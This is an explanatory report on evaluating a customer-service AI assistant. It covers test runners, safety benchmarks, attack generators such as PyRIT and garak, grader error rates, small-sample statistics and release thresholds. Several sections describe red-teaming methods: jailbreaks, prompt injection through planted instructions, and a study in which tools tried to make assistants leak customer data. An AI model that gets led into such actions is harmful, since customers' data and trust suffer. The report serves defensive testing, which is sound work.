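Inspect is a test runner from the UK AI Security Institute. A developer writes a task in Python that combines test cases, the steps for getting an answer and a scoring method. Inspect then produces a score and a log of every run.

Promptfoo runs tests and generates attacks. Its configuration file lists the test data, prompts, model or application, and scoring criteria, which are the same parts OpenAI (2026) names for its own evaluation product. The supplier could enter its exit-fee question, the address of its assistant, and a rule that the answer must not offer a refund.

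Project Moonshot, from AI Verify Foundation, is a test runner with built-in benchmarks. The user picks a "cookbook", a group of tests for one risk, and receives a grade for each test. As the foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* explains, the cookbook for undesirable content includes 900 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts cover 12 categories, such as hate and self-harm, and a small classifier grades the answers.

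garak, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is an attack generator that mostly sends known attacks. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, explain that it usually checks replies by looking for particular words, and that its report lists every prompt, reply and verdict.

Microsoft's PyRIT starts from a goal, such as getting the supplier's assistant to issue a $60 credit. One language model writes an attack, and another reads the assistant's reply and decides whether the attack worked and whether to continue. PyRIT outputs the conversation and the verdict.

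Ragas uses a language model to score applications that retrieve documents, based on the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists four of these scores: faithfulness (groundedness), answer relevancy, context precision and context recall. The supplier's reply about moving house should score 0.6 for faithfulness.

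The table shows each tool's main uses. The release dates come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compared 16 products on 9 November.

| Tool | Owner and status | Hallucination | Bias | Toxicity | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute; released November 2026 | Runs the team's tests | Runs the team's tests | Runs the team's tests | Runs the team's tests |
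| Promptfoo | OpenAI; released October 2026 | Runs the team's tests | Runs the team's tests | Also generates attacks | Also generates attacks |
| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation; still adding tests in January 2026 | General knowledge questions | A data set on occupations | AILuminate and others | 251 fixed prompts |
| garak | NVIDIA; released October 2026 | – | – | Fixed harmful requests | Known attacks |
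| PyRIT | Microsoft; released September 2026 | – | – | Generated attacks | Generated attacks |
| Ragas | Exploding Gradients; in use in an October 2026 study | Groundedness and retrieval scores | – | – | – |

### Changes of ownership and shutdowns

Promptfoo became part of OpenAI in 2026. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep it open source and said that more than 350,000 developers had used it. Its code is still under an open licence. However, a company that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's now relies on software that OpenAI owns. The company can reduce this problem by writing its own grading rules and reading the failed answers.

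OpenAI also scheduled its older hosted product, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warns that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than a failed one, because the release system may still report a pass. The supplier can guard against this by counting results. For example, 40 test cases run three times each should produce 120 answers, so the release should stop if the report contains none. Keeping the test cases in plain files makes it easier to change test runners.

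A tool's current state is worth checking before choosing it. GovTech's *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools* (February 2025) describes garak as slightly outdated, but NVIDIA has since released new versions. DeepTeam, a similar attack generator, had its latest release in November 2025, but its developers were still changing the code in October 2026.

### When a benchmark fits an application

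Moonshot's hallucination cookbook includes MMLU, a benchmark of 17,487 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and US history. The supplier's assistant should decline most of them as off-topic, so a low score could mean that it works as intended. MMLU also doesn't test whether the assistant states the exit fee correctly.

IMDA recommends a public benchmark only if it is well designed and represents the application's context. The supplier can check this by asking four questions:

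- Does the benchmark define failure as the company does? AILuminate's financial category fails advice that lacks a disclaimer, which may not suit an assistant that has to explain payment plans.
- Do the prompts resemble customers' messages? IMDA warns that testing a conversational chatbot only with multiple-choice questions gives meaningless results.
- Has the model already seen the prompts? GovTech warns that developers have often used RealToxicityPrompts, a large public set, in safety training. Most models have also learned to resist the standard wording of a famous jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", although variants can still work.
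- Does the grader measure the right thing? Moonshot's default grader for AILuminate looks for harmful answers. To count refusals, the team would have to use a different judge and write its own criteria.

A benchmark that fails one of these checks may still be a useful source of ideas. GovTech suggests using public prompts as examples when writing new ones for a particular product.

### How much companies rely on benchmarks

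Only five of the 17 cases in the Singapore pilot used benchmarking, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Ten simulated unusual situations, nine used test data written for the application, and seven used red teaming. Many cases combined methods.

The companies used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, data disclosure and security. For example, the testing firm AIDX checked Synapxe's health chatbot against content safety benchmarks. No company used benchmarks to test whether answers from its own documents were accurate and complete, even though 13 of the 17 cases reported difficulty in finding or generating relevant test data.

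Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and none reported using a general suite such as MMLU to evaluate a finished product. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for their purposes, but he was also among those who consulted benchmarks or leaderboards when choosing a model. The objection is therefore mainly to using general scores as evidence about a particular product.

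Benchmarks are still worth using when a risk is much the same everywhere. For example, a model that encourages suicide has failed whether it is deployed by an airline, a bank or an electricity supplier. Writing 900 prompts at five minutes each would take one person 75 hours, while AILuminate's prompts are ready to run. A shared set also lets a company compare its application with similar ones, which it cannot do with private prompts.

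IMDA's guidelines from January 2026 list core benchmarks for some common contexts:

| Risk | Core benchmarks | Availability in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Facts about Singapore and Southeast Asia, and Singapore's law | In development |
| Bias in decision making | None | – |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate for Western contexts; others for Singapore and Southeast Asia | AILuminate available, others in development |
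| Data leakage | None | – |
| Hostile prompts | AILuminate Jailbreak, PINT, CyberSecEval 4 and BIPIA | AILuminate Jailbreak in development, PINT on request, the other two available |

IMDA recommends no benchmark for bias because the definition of fairness depends on the use, and none for data leakage because sensitive data differ between applications. It also cautions that benchmarks for hostile prompts may need adapting for a particular application. So although the regulator favours shared tests, it expects companies to write many of their own.

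### How far attack tools agree

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four attack tools on the same ten applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant. Each tool tried 46 scenarios three times. Each scenario had a forbidden outcome, such as emailing a customer's order history to a seller. The researchers used the applications' records, rather than the tools' own verdicts, to determine whether an attack had worked.

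| Tool | Successful runs out of 138 | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 |

The tools mostly found the same weaknesses. At least one of the four succeeded in 18 scenarios, and all four succeeded in 12 of these. PyRIT and Dreadnode together accounted for 17. In four scenarios, only one tool succeeded, and only in one of its three attempts. Running the same tool more often might therefore have found as many weaknesses as adding another tool.

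In the other 28 scenarios, including both for the banking assistant, no tool succeeded. This is weak evidence that those applications are safe, because the tests allowed only one planted text per attempt in indirect attacks and ten messages in direct ones. CAISI's red teamers, who could keep developing their attacks, were much more successful than the standard attacks. But most of the applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, so stronger models might resist some attacks that worked in these tests.

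Success rates that different tools report for themselves are much harder to compare. Brokman and colleagues tested late-2024 versions of four tools on the same models, without any application around them. For jailbreaks against GPT-4o, the results were:

| Tool | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error from wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1 points |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9 points |
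| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3 points |
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8 points |

The gap between the two lower rates and the two higher ones is larger than the margins of error, so wrong verdicts alone do not explain it. The tools also used different attacks. If the supplier switched from Giskard to garak between two releases, its assistant could appear far less safe even if it had not changed.

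### How often ready-made graders are wrong

Brokman and colleagues found that garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37% in the worst case. Some errors had simple causes. One rule treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful attack because it required a colon after a name. Language models used as judges also made errors. One identified harmful instructions in a reply but passed it because another part contained a refusal.

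Those versions are two years old, but newer graders also miss attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automatic verdicts with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The two agreed on 89%, but the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. These errors would make the tool understate high success rates and overstate low ones. With the correction for grader errors, a reported rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 51%, and a reported 3% would mean about 1%.

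Prompt-injection detectors, which companies can use as filters or graders, vary even more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several on harmless data returned by agents' tools. On data from a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, one detector flagged nothing, while another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 had flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, so the supplier could not use a good result on emails to predict how the detector would handle account records.

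Ragas has done better in comparisons with people. *ragR* (2026) tested a version for the programming language R. That version's faithfulness verdicts agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of items, and its verdicts on whether retrieved passages were relevant agreed on 81% to 88%. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with Ragas's scores, which were slightly higher on average. These studies used public questions or small samples, so the supplier would still have to validate Ragas on its own tariff answers.

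### What the supplier can use and what it must write

The supplier needs only one test runner, and either Promptfoo or Inspect would work. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check that a tool can attack the real application and not just the model on its own.

| Dimension | Usable unchanged | What the supplier must write |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Ragas's method for scoring groundedness | Billing questions with expected answers, questions about discontinued tariffs, and off-topic questions |
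| Bias | The test runner only | Pairs of credit requests that differ only in the customer's name or fluency |
| Toxicity | AILuminate's 200 prompts on hate and self-harm | Local insults, safe questions that look dangerous, and messages from customers in distress |
| Prompt injection | garak's known attacks | Goals for PyRIT, forms with planted instructions, and rules that check the account balance |

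Even the AILuminate prompts on self-harm cover only part of what the supplier wants. A bare refusal would probably pass because it does not encourage self-harm, but the supplier's definition requires the assistant to give a crisis line number.

IMDA suggests writing at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, as a rough guide. A language model can help draft them. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Verify AI used one to generate questions for a road safety chatbot from the chatbot's source document. The supplier could do the same with its tariff sheet, then add real questions from its service staff.

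## The minimal prototype: what a small test can and cannot show

A minimal prototype is a first working pipeline that has all the parts of a full one but only a few dozen test cases on one or two dimensions. With it, the team can find out whether the supplier's definitions and grader work before the supplier spends weeks writing several hundred test cases.

A prototype differs from a demonstration, in which a presenter shows managers questions that the assistant answers well. Because the presenter chose questions the assistant answers well, its answers are poor evidence of how it handles other questions. A prototype also differs from a vibe check, in which a developer chats with the assistant and forms an impression without first writing down what would count as a failure. A vibe check can find real faults, but a colleague cannot repeat it on next month's version and compare the results.

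### Thirty questions about tariffs

The supplier begins with hallucination, the first item in its testing order. In January 2026, Anthropic advised teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including the checks that developers already make by hand. The supplier's assistant has not launched, so there are no customer failures to draw on, and the closest substitute is the service staff's notes on questions that callers often misunderstand. From these, the team writes 30 cases: 12 on moving house, eight on solar payments, five on power cuts and medical equipment, and five that the documents do not answer.

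Six of the 12 customers in the moving-house cases owe the exit fee and six do not. If all of them owed it, an assistant that told everyone to pay would pass the test. Anthropic had to balance its tests of web search in its own chatbot in a similar way, because a test made up only of questions that need a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

One language model judges the 30 answers, and a member of the service staff reads all of them without seeing its verdicts. The judge fails 11 answers. The staff member finds that one of these is correct and that the expected answer contained an old deadline, which leaves ten failures, or 33%. Seven of the ten quote last year's tariff sheet, which is still in the document store.

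An engineer removes the sheet and reruns the 30 cases. All seven answers are now correct, but a case that had passed now fails because only the old sheet explained how to give notice by post. That leaves four failures.

If each case takes 15 minutes to write and each answer three minutes to read, the two rounds take about 10½ hours, not counting the meetings where the team defined a failure. AI Verify Foundation reports that many tests in the Singapore pilot took the deployer and the testing firm 50 to 100 hours combined over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used a few hundred cases. The supplier can expect similar effort when it expands its test, since most companies in the pilot had trouble finding test data.

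### How teams start in practice

Many teams begin less formally than this. Van der Maden and colleagues held their 19 interviews by video, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, at organisations from startups with fewer than five people to very large companies. Most built products on models that other companies had developed.

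Twelve of the 19 began with vibe checks, and one called them "irreplaceable". Only three could explain fairly clearly what they did. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded a mark in a large spreadsheet. A researcher at an educational company wrote down what he liked and disliked about the model's stories, then turned his notes into criteria. A data scientist used his first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of answers for users to rate.

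Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. The interviews support the claim that vibe checks help a team discover what to measure. They are weaker evidence that the checks are necessary, because people described their own habits and nobody compared teams that did and did not use vibe checks.

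Besides the ten interviewees who struggled to agree with colleagues on an aim, 13 had trouble defining the quality they wanted to measure or what counted as a good result. One said that a list of banned words does not work for a music catalogue, because song lyrics contain every word on it and one artist is called Child Abuse. Another's colleagues said that relevance was too hard to measure. A prototype cannot settle such questions, but it makes the team face them with 30 answers rather than 300.

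Two people can also draw opposite conclusions from vibe checks of the same model. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82% had tested models this way. The researchers describe vibe checks as tests in which people adapt both the questions and the standard of judgment to themselves. To imitate this, they had language models rewrite programming tasks for simulated users and judge the answers from each user's point of view. In one comparison of two models, a simulated beginner preferred the first in 3% of cases with the original tasks and 77% with the personalised ones. When the tasks were rewritten without being personalised, the figure was 6%. No real beginner took part, but the result suggests why a developer and a service manager might disagree about the supplier's assistant after an hour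 with it.

Even a large software company relies heavily on manual work. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and received 332 survey responses, 182 of them about features built on language models. Manual effort was a challenge for 76.6% of respondents, and 36.3% reported missing or inconsistent evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport these figures, writing that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation. The survey's response rate was below 3%, so its percentages may not be typical even of Microsoft.

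One Microsoft interviewee said engineers often expect an evaluation to work like ordinary software tests, which should all pass. He thought a benchmark with 63 failures could be acceptable because it shows the system's limits. The supplier's managers may need to hear this before they see a first result of 33%.

### What 30 cases can detect

The formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent cases, where *p* is now the failure rate. Thirty cases are almost certain to expose a common failure and will probably miss a rare one:

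| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 30 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 29,956 |

Even if all 30 answers had been correct, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate 30 correct answers in a row would occur 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ = 0.05). A quick approximation for this upper limit, 3/*n*, gives 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the supplier's maximum of 2%, the team would need 149 cases without a failure, so a prototype can show that the assistant is not ready but not that it is ready.

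These calculations treat the cases as a random sample of customers' questions, but the supplier chose questions that people tend to get wrong. Its assistant may therefore fail 33% of them but only 5% of the questions it receives in an ordinary week. Choosing hard questions makes the prototype better at finding faults but worse at predicting how many customers a fault will affect. To estimate that number, the team needs questions drawn at random from real conversations or calls.

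A report should give a range along with the failure rate, but the usual formula for that range is misleading for a test this small. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is now the measured rate. With no failures in 30 cases, the range runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. Such formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

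For a single pass or failure rate, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))]/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the four remaining failures in 30 give a range from 5% to 30%. No failures would give 0% to 11%. The 11% is slightly above 9.5% because the interval allows for error in both directions.

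Arawjo based his advice on simulations of tests with 15 to 100 cases. He also warns against bootstrapping, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. Its ranges were too narrow for nearly every kind of small test. His own software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. He notes that Promptfoo, one of the test runners the supplier might choose, does not report uncertainty, so the team would have to calculate the range separately.

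For any desired confidence *C*, the number of cases needed to see at least one failure is:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*)

For a 0.01% failure rate and 99.99% confidence, this gives the 92,000 prompts mentioned earlier. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI also gives the mistaken figure of 10,000 in a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot. The correct figure strengthens his conclusion that teams cannot find rare failures by brute force alone.

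### Comparing two versions

After the engineer removed the old tariff sheet, failures fell from ten to four. Because both versions answered the same 30 questions, the team can compare them case by case. The verdict changed in eight cases, seven for the better and one for the worse.

Arawjo recommends McNemar's test for this. Like the sign test for pairs of customers' names, it leaves out the 22 unchanged cases and treats the other eight as coin tosses. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 about 7% of the time. That calculation is too conservative with so few cases, so Arawjo uses a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of splits exactly as uneven as the observed one and gives 3.9%. The team has better evidence than either percentage, because all seven corrected answers had quoted the sheet that the engineer removed.

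Smaller improvements require many more cases. If the team writes separate questions for each version, the number needed per version is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true pass rates. The factor of 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. The formula gives 36 cases for a rise from 50% to 80% and 432 for a rise from 90% to 95%. A slightly more exact version gives 39 and 435.

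Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed to compare them. Suppose the new version corrects 6% of answers and spoils 1%, which also raises the pass rate by five points. McNemar's test would then need about 220 questions in total. The reduction is smaller if many verdicts change in both directions.

Anthropic accepts small tests early on because the first changes to a product often have large effects, and the numbers are consistent with that reasoning. Once the supplier's assistant passes 90% of cases, however, 30 questions will rarely distinguish a real improvement from luck. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter and calculating the number of cases needed to detect it before comparing systems. For example, the supplier could decide to act on a five-point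 change in answers about exit fees but only on a larger one in answers about solar payments.

### Running each case more than once

An assistant that succeeds on 75% of runs has a 42% chance of three successes in a row, but a 98% chance of at least one success in three (1 − 0.25³). One success is often enough for programmers, because they can try several pieces of code and keep one that works. A customer who asks about the exit fee usually gets one answer and acts on it, so the supplier needs the assistant to succeed consistently.

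The 42% assumes that every case has the same 75% success rate. The same average can come from quite different patterns:

| Pattern | Average success per run | Cases expected to pass three times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Every case succeeds on 75% of runs | 75% | 42% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed on 50% of runs | 75% | 56% |
| Three quarters always succeed, the rest never do | 75% | 75% |

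The last pattern points to a persistent fault, such as a missing document, in a quarter of the cases. The first suggests that the model is unreliable even when it has what it needs. The team needs separate results for each case to tell the two patterns apart, as it does with repeated attacks.

Chrome for Developers' *Build your evaluation pipeline* suggests generating five to ten answers for every test case and reporting a "stability rate", which would be 80% for a case that passes eight of ten runs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, since the 95% Wilson interval for eight passes runs from 49% to 94%. Repetition is more useful for exposing intermittent failures. If the assistant gets a question wrong on 20% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer is 20% with one run, 49% with three and 89% with ten.

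Running 30 cases three times produces 90 answers, but they contain less information about customers' questions than 90 different cases would. With *m* cases, *k* runs each and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same case, the equivalent number of independent answers is:

*mk*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

If *ρ* is 0.5, the supplier's 90 answers provide as much information as 45 independent ones. If every run of a case gets the same verdict, *ρ* is 1 and the extra runs add no information. Calculating the margin of error as if all 90 answers were independent would make the result look more precise than it is. Still, extra runs don't require new questions, and the supplier can reserve them for cases where a single wrong answer is serious, such as those about home ventilators.

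### The argument for starting small

The argument for starting at once with a few dozen cases is that a new assistant fails often, so a few cases will reveal its main faults. The team learns what counts as a failure partly by reading answers, so it would have to rewrite many of the cases in a large suite. Tests also become harder to write once a product is live, so the team should not wait until it has hundreds. It can add more cases to a small suite later.

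Some experimental evidence suggests that early rounds of testing find the most problems. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) built a system that proposes difficult test cases, asks the user why an answer is wrong, and suggests a change to the system prompt. They simulated eight rounds on a comment moderation task, with fixed rules in place of human users. Accuracy on separate comments rose from 41% to 52% after the first round. The next six rounds together added seven points, and the eighth added none.

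The main objection is that the most frequent failures are not always the most harmful. If the assistant disclosed another customer's data in 1% of conversations, 30 random cases would miss the problem 74% of the time. The supplier's 30 tariff questions might never trigger such a disclosure. A capable model may also answer a few easy questions correctly from the start, so the team would learn little from them. The premise is therefore sound for wrong answers about exit fees but weak for leaks, attacks and rare medical emergencies.

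Research on criteria drift found that reading answers changes people's standards. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that she did not know what good looked like before a product's release. If the supplier had written 300 expected answers and then decided that "usually $75" was a failure, it might have had to revise dozens of them. But it knew some standards before the assistant produced any answers. The law forbids certain kinds of discrimination, the tariff sheet gives the exit fee, and the credit limit is $50. Reading answers also clarifies only the standards that the questions involve. Reading 30 tariff answers would not show whether the assistant treats customers with foreign names differently.

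Anthropic argues that a team can turn product requirements directly into test cases early in development, but if it waits, it has to work out from a live system what success was supposed to mean. Nahar and colleagues report that some teams at Microsoft avoided automated testing to move quickly and later ran into drawbacks. An engineer who worked on a healthcare speech system told van der Maden and colleagues that a team should have its evaluation tools ready before it builds the product's functions.

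But a late start can succeed. In one of Anthropic's own examples, the team behind Bolt, an app-building tool, began writing evaluations after its agent was already in wide use and had a working system within three months. The developers of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, also relied at first on feedback from staff and outside users. They then added tests for narrow behaviors, such as file editing, and later for broader ones, such as making code needlessly complicated. A team with a live product can also draw on real failures, which Anthropic recommends as test cases, though the supplier's customers would have to receive wrong answers first. More importantly, the drawbacks of waiting are a reason to start early, which a company could also do with a comprehensive suite.

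Small suites do grow when someone has the time and the tools. Lee and Kahng also tested their system on 16 people, mostly in their twenties, whom they had recruited from university mailing lists. Each participant wrote instructions for moderating comments, once with the full system and once with a simpler version that had no help with test cases or prompts. Everyone started with three test cases and had up to ten minutes:

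| Result | Full system | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test cases at the end | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Share of test cases that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Share of 24 types of content that the cases covered | 58% | 49% |
| Agreement between the model and the participant (F1 score) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The suites grew quickly in both conditions, but even those built with help missed 42% of the content types. The better agreement may not be due to the larger suites, because the full system also suggested changes to the instructions. Ten minutes in an experiment are also weak evidence of what a busy company will do over a year.

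Interviews suggest that prototypes often stop growing. Eleven of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study had tried to turn informal checks into reusable methods, and most had not got as far as they wanted. A practitioner interviewed by Lee and Kahng said that three developers held sessions of one or two hours, tried roughly 100 queries in all, and finalized the system prompt if the results looked good. Another said that human review was feasible only about once a month. A prototype is more likely to grow if someone is responsible for it. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the evaluation software while product teams and subject experts write most of the test cases.

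### Evidence on starting small or large

The studies of practice do not settle whether a company should begin with a prototype or a comprehensive suite. The CHI interviews and the Singapore pilot did not compare the two, and Anthropic bases its advice on its own work and its customers' work. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the solutions they found with alternatives. Many Microsoft teams recommended their own methods, but they might have recommended other methods as strongly if they had used those instead.

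Lee and Kahng's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, but it tested ways of enlarging a suite, and all participants began with the same three cases. Lee and Kahng also cite research in which teams using CheckList, a tool for producing broad suites of checks, found substantially more useful bugs than with ad hoc evaluation. That result favours writing tests systematically over vibe checks. But the supplier's 30 cases are also systematic, so the result does not show whether the company should write 300 before it begins.

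## Passing marks and what to do with a result

A passing mark is the result an application must reach on a safety dimension before release. The supplier's mark for false tariff statements is a failure rate of at most 2%. A test can show that the assistant gets 3% of tariff answers wrong, but not whether that rate is acceptable. That depends on how much a wrong answer hurts a customer, what help the customer would get otherwise, and how much the supplier will pay to prevent errors. As van der Maden and colleagues point out, setting a mark involves a value judgment about what performance is acceptable.

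For the same reason, IMDA rejects a universal passing mark. Hallucination does little damage in an application that writes poetry but could do real harm in one that screens immigrants.

Some testers prefer grades to a single passing mark. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes an index with five levels instead of pass or fail. Managers learn more from five levels, but someone still has to decide which level is good enough for release.

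### Hard gates

A hard gate is a passing mark that allows no known failure. IMDA recommends it for severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or dangerous replies about self-harm. It also uses the term for limits that a regulator imposes, such as 95% accuracy in detecting fraud, even if they allow some errors. The supplier sets a hard gate for advice to customers who depend on medical equipment during power cuts.

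An application that passes a hard gate can still fail in use. According to IMDA, a pass means the developer has dealt with the known failures the benchmark covers.

A hard gate is also easier to pass with fewer test cases. If the assistant gives wrong advice on 2% of questions about medical equipment, it has a 90% chance of passing with five cases (0.98⁵) but a 13% chance with 100. The supplier should therefore fix the number of cases along with the passing mark.

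Grading errors can also make a good assistant fail. The supplier's LLM judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers, so even a flawless assistant would have only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 cases without a flag. A person therefore has to confirm each flag before it counts as a failure.

### Marks based on a comparison

When the harm is less severe, the team can compare the assistant with an alternative, such as the people who used to do the work. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect the assistant to do at least as well as they did. Suppose service staff get 4% of tariff questions wrong and the assistant gets 3% wrong. The comparison is fair only if both answered the same questions and the same grader checked them. Even then, the assistant's errors may be more harmful, because it may repeat the same wrong fee to everyone who asks, while an employee's slip misleads one caller.

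Comparing the deployed system with the underlying model shows whether the company's additions have made it less safe. Llama-3-8B would fail this check, because it gave far more unsafe answers once researchers added documents. The comparison doesn't help with tariff questions, because the underlying model has never seen the supplier's documents.

Leaderboards are another reference point, mostly for models. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* tests how often models refuse or safely redirect requests for undesirable content. A rate of 88% or more puts a model in the top third, and 84% or less puts it in the bottom third. Each model gets 50 hostile prompts across four settings. Even if this yields 200 independent answers, the margin of error is nearly five points, more than the four-point gap between the top and bottom thirds. A place in the top third also shows only that most other models did worse.

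A company that has an earlier version of its model can require the new one to be at least as safe. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a similar aim for a chatbot that answers questions using the UK government's website. Each new version was meant to improve at least one of six qualities, such as groundedness or completeness, without compromising the others.

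Taken literally, that rule would block almost every release. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and each of its six scores is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. If the scores vary independently, the probability that none falls is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The team therefore has to tolerate small declines, perhaps of one percentage point. But a score that drops one point in each of ten releases ends up ten points lower, so the team should also set a fixed minimum for each score.

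For a new kind of product, IMDA suggests basing the passing mark on a quick sample test. Goh and colleagues likewise recommend using the first results as a baseline. But a mark set this way reflects what the assistant can do rather than what customers should have to accept. After the first fix, 4 of the supplier's 30 prototype answers (13%) still failed. A maximum failure rate of 10% would be a sensible target for the next version but a poor standard for release, since it allows 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000.

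### Setting the mark before the test

IMDA advises companies to set passing marks before testing, so that they think about which risks they would accept and don't choose a mark to fit the result. For example, if the supplier has announced a launch date and the final test gives a failure rate of 3%, that rate will probably start to look acceptable unless someone has already written down a mark.

It also allows changes afterwards if the team has evidence for them and records them. The team might tighten a mark after reading the failures and finding them more harmful than expected, or relax one after the company adds a safeguard that makes the failures less harmful. In both cases the reason is a new fact about harm rather than a disappointing score.

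If the safeguard is part of the application, testing again is better than relaxing the mark. For example, the supplier could have staff check every answer about exit fees before the customer sees it. The team can then measure how often wrong answers get past the staff and compare that rate with the original 2%.

A team can also weaken a passing mark without changing it, by repeating the test until the assistant passes. If an inadequate version has a 20% chance of passing each run by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). The supplier should decide in advance how many runs to do and count them all.

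### GovTech's 95% mark

Goh and colleagues tested two chatbots that GovTech was preparing to release to the public. They used 1,600 basic prompts and 21 attack versions of each, which made 33,600 intermediate prompts. The two chatbots responded quite differently. A language model was the most effective grader for recognising refusals. Goh and colleagues report that the tests exposed risks early enough to fix and made stakeholders more confident. They do not publish the scores, so readers cannot tell how safe either chatbot was or how much it improved.

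After the pilot, GovTech developed a testing service called Litmus for other government teams. GovTech's *How It Works* lists tests for role-play attacks, toxic and harmful content, medical advice and political questions. In May 2025, the product page still labelled Litmus a proof of concept. By November, GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) was advising agencies to test their systems with it before launch.

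According to IMDA, Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default passing mark of 95% safe answers, which teams can adjust. IMDA reasons that most users are harmless, some will try simple attacks, and no application can resist every ingenious attack. Because the prompts are designed to provoke unsafe answers, a score of 95% does not mean that 5% of ordinary users would get one.

A mark of 95% allows 80 failures in 1,600 answers, and the average does not reveal what they are. Suppose that each of the four categories has 400 prompts, and two chatbots produce these failures:

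| Category | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 20 | 0 |
| Undesirable content | 20 | 0 |
| Specialised advice | 20 | 80 |
| Political content | 20 | 0 |
| Safe answers overall | 95% | 95% |

Both chatbots pass, although B gives harmful advice for one in five of the prompts designed to elicit it. Requiring 95% in each category would stop B but not A. GovTech therefore adds a hard gate that requires investigation and a remedy for even a single case of harmful specialised advice, or of an answer that could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score. Neither chatbot is ready under that rule.

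Combining easy and hard prompts can distort the average even more. If GovTech had pooled all 35,200 prompts from its pilot, a chatbot that failed every basic prompt and resisted every attack template would have scored 95.5%. A real chatbot is unlikely to behave that way, but the basic prompts would count for very little in a pooled score. Goh and colleagues kept the two levels separate.

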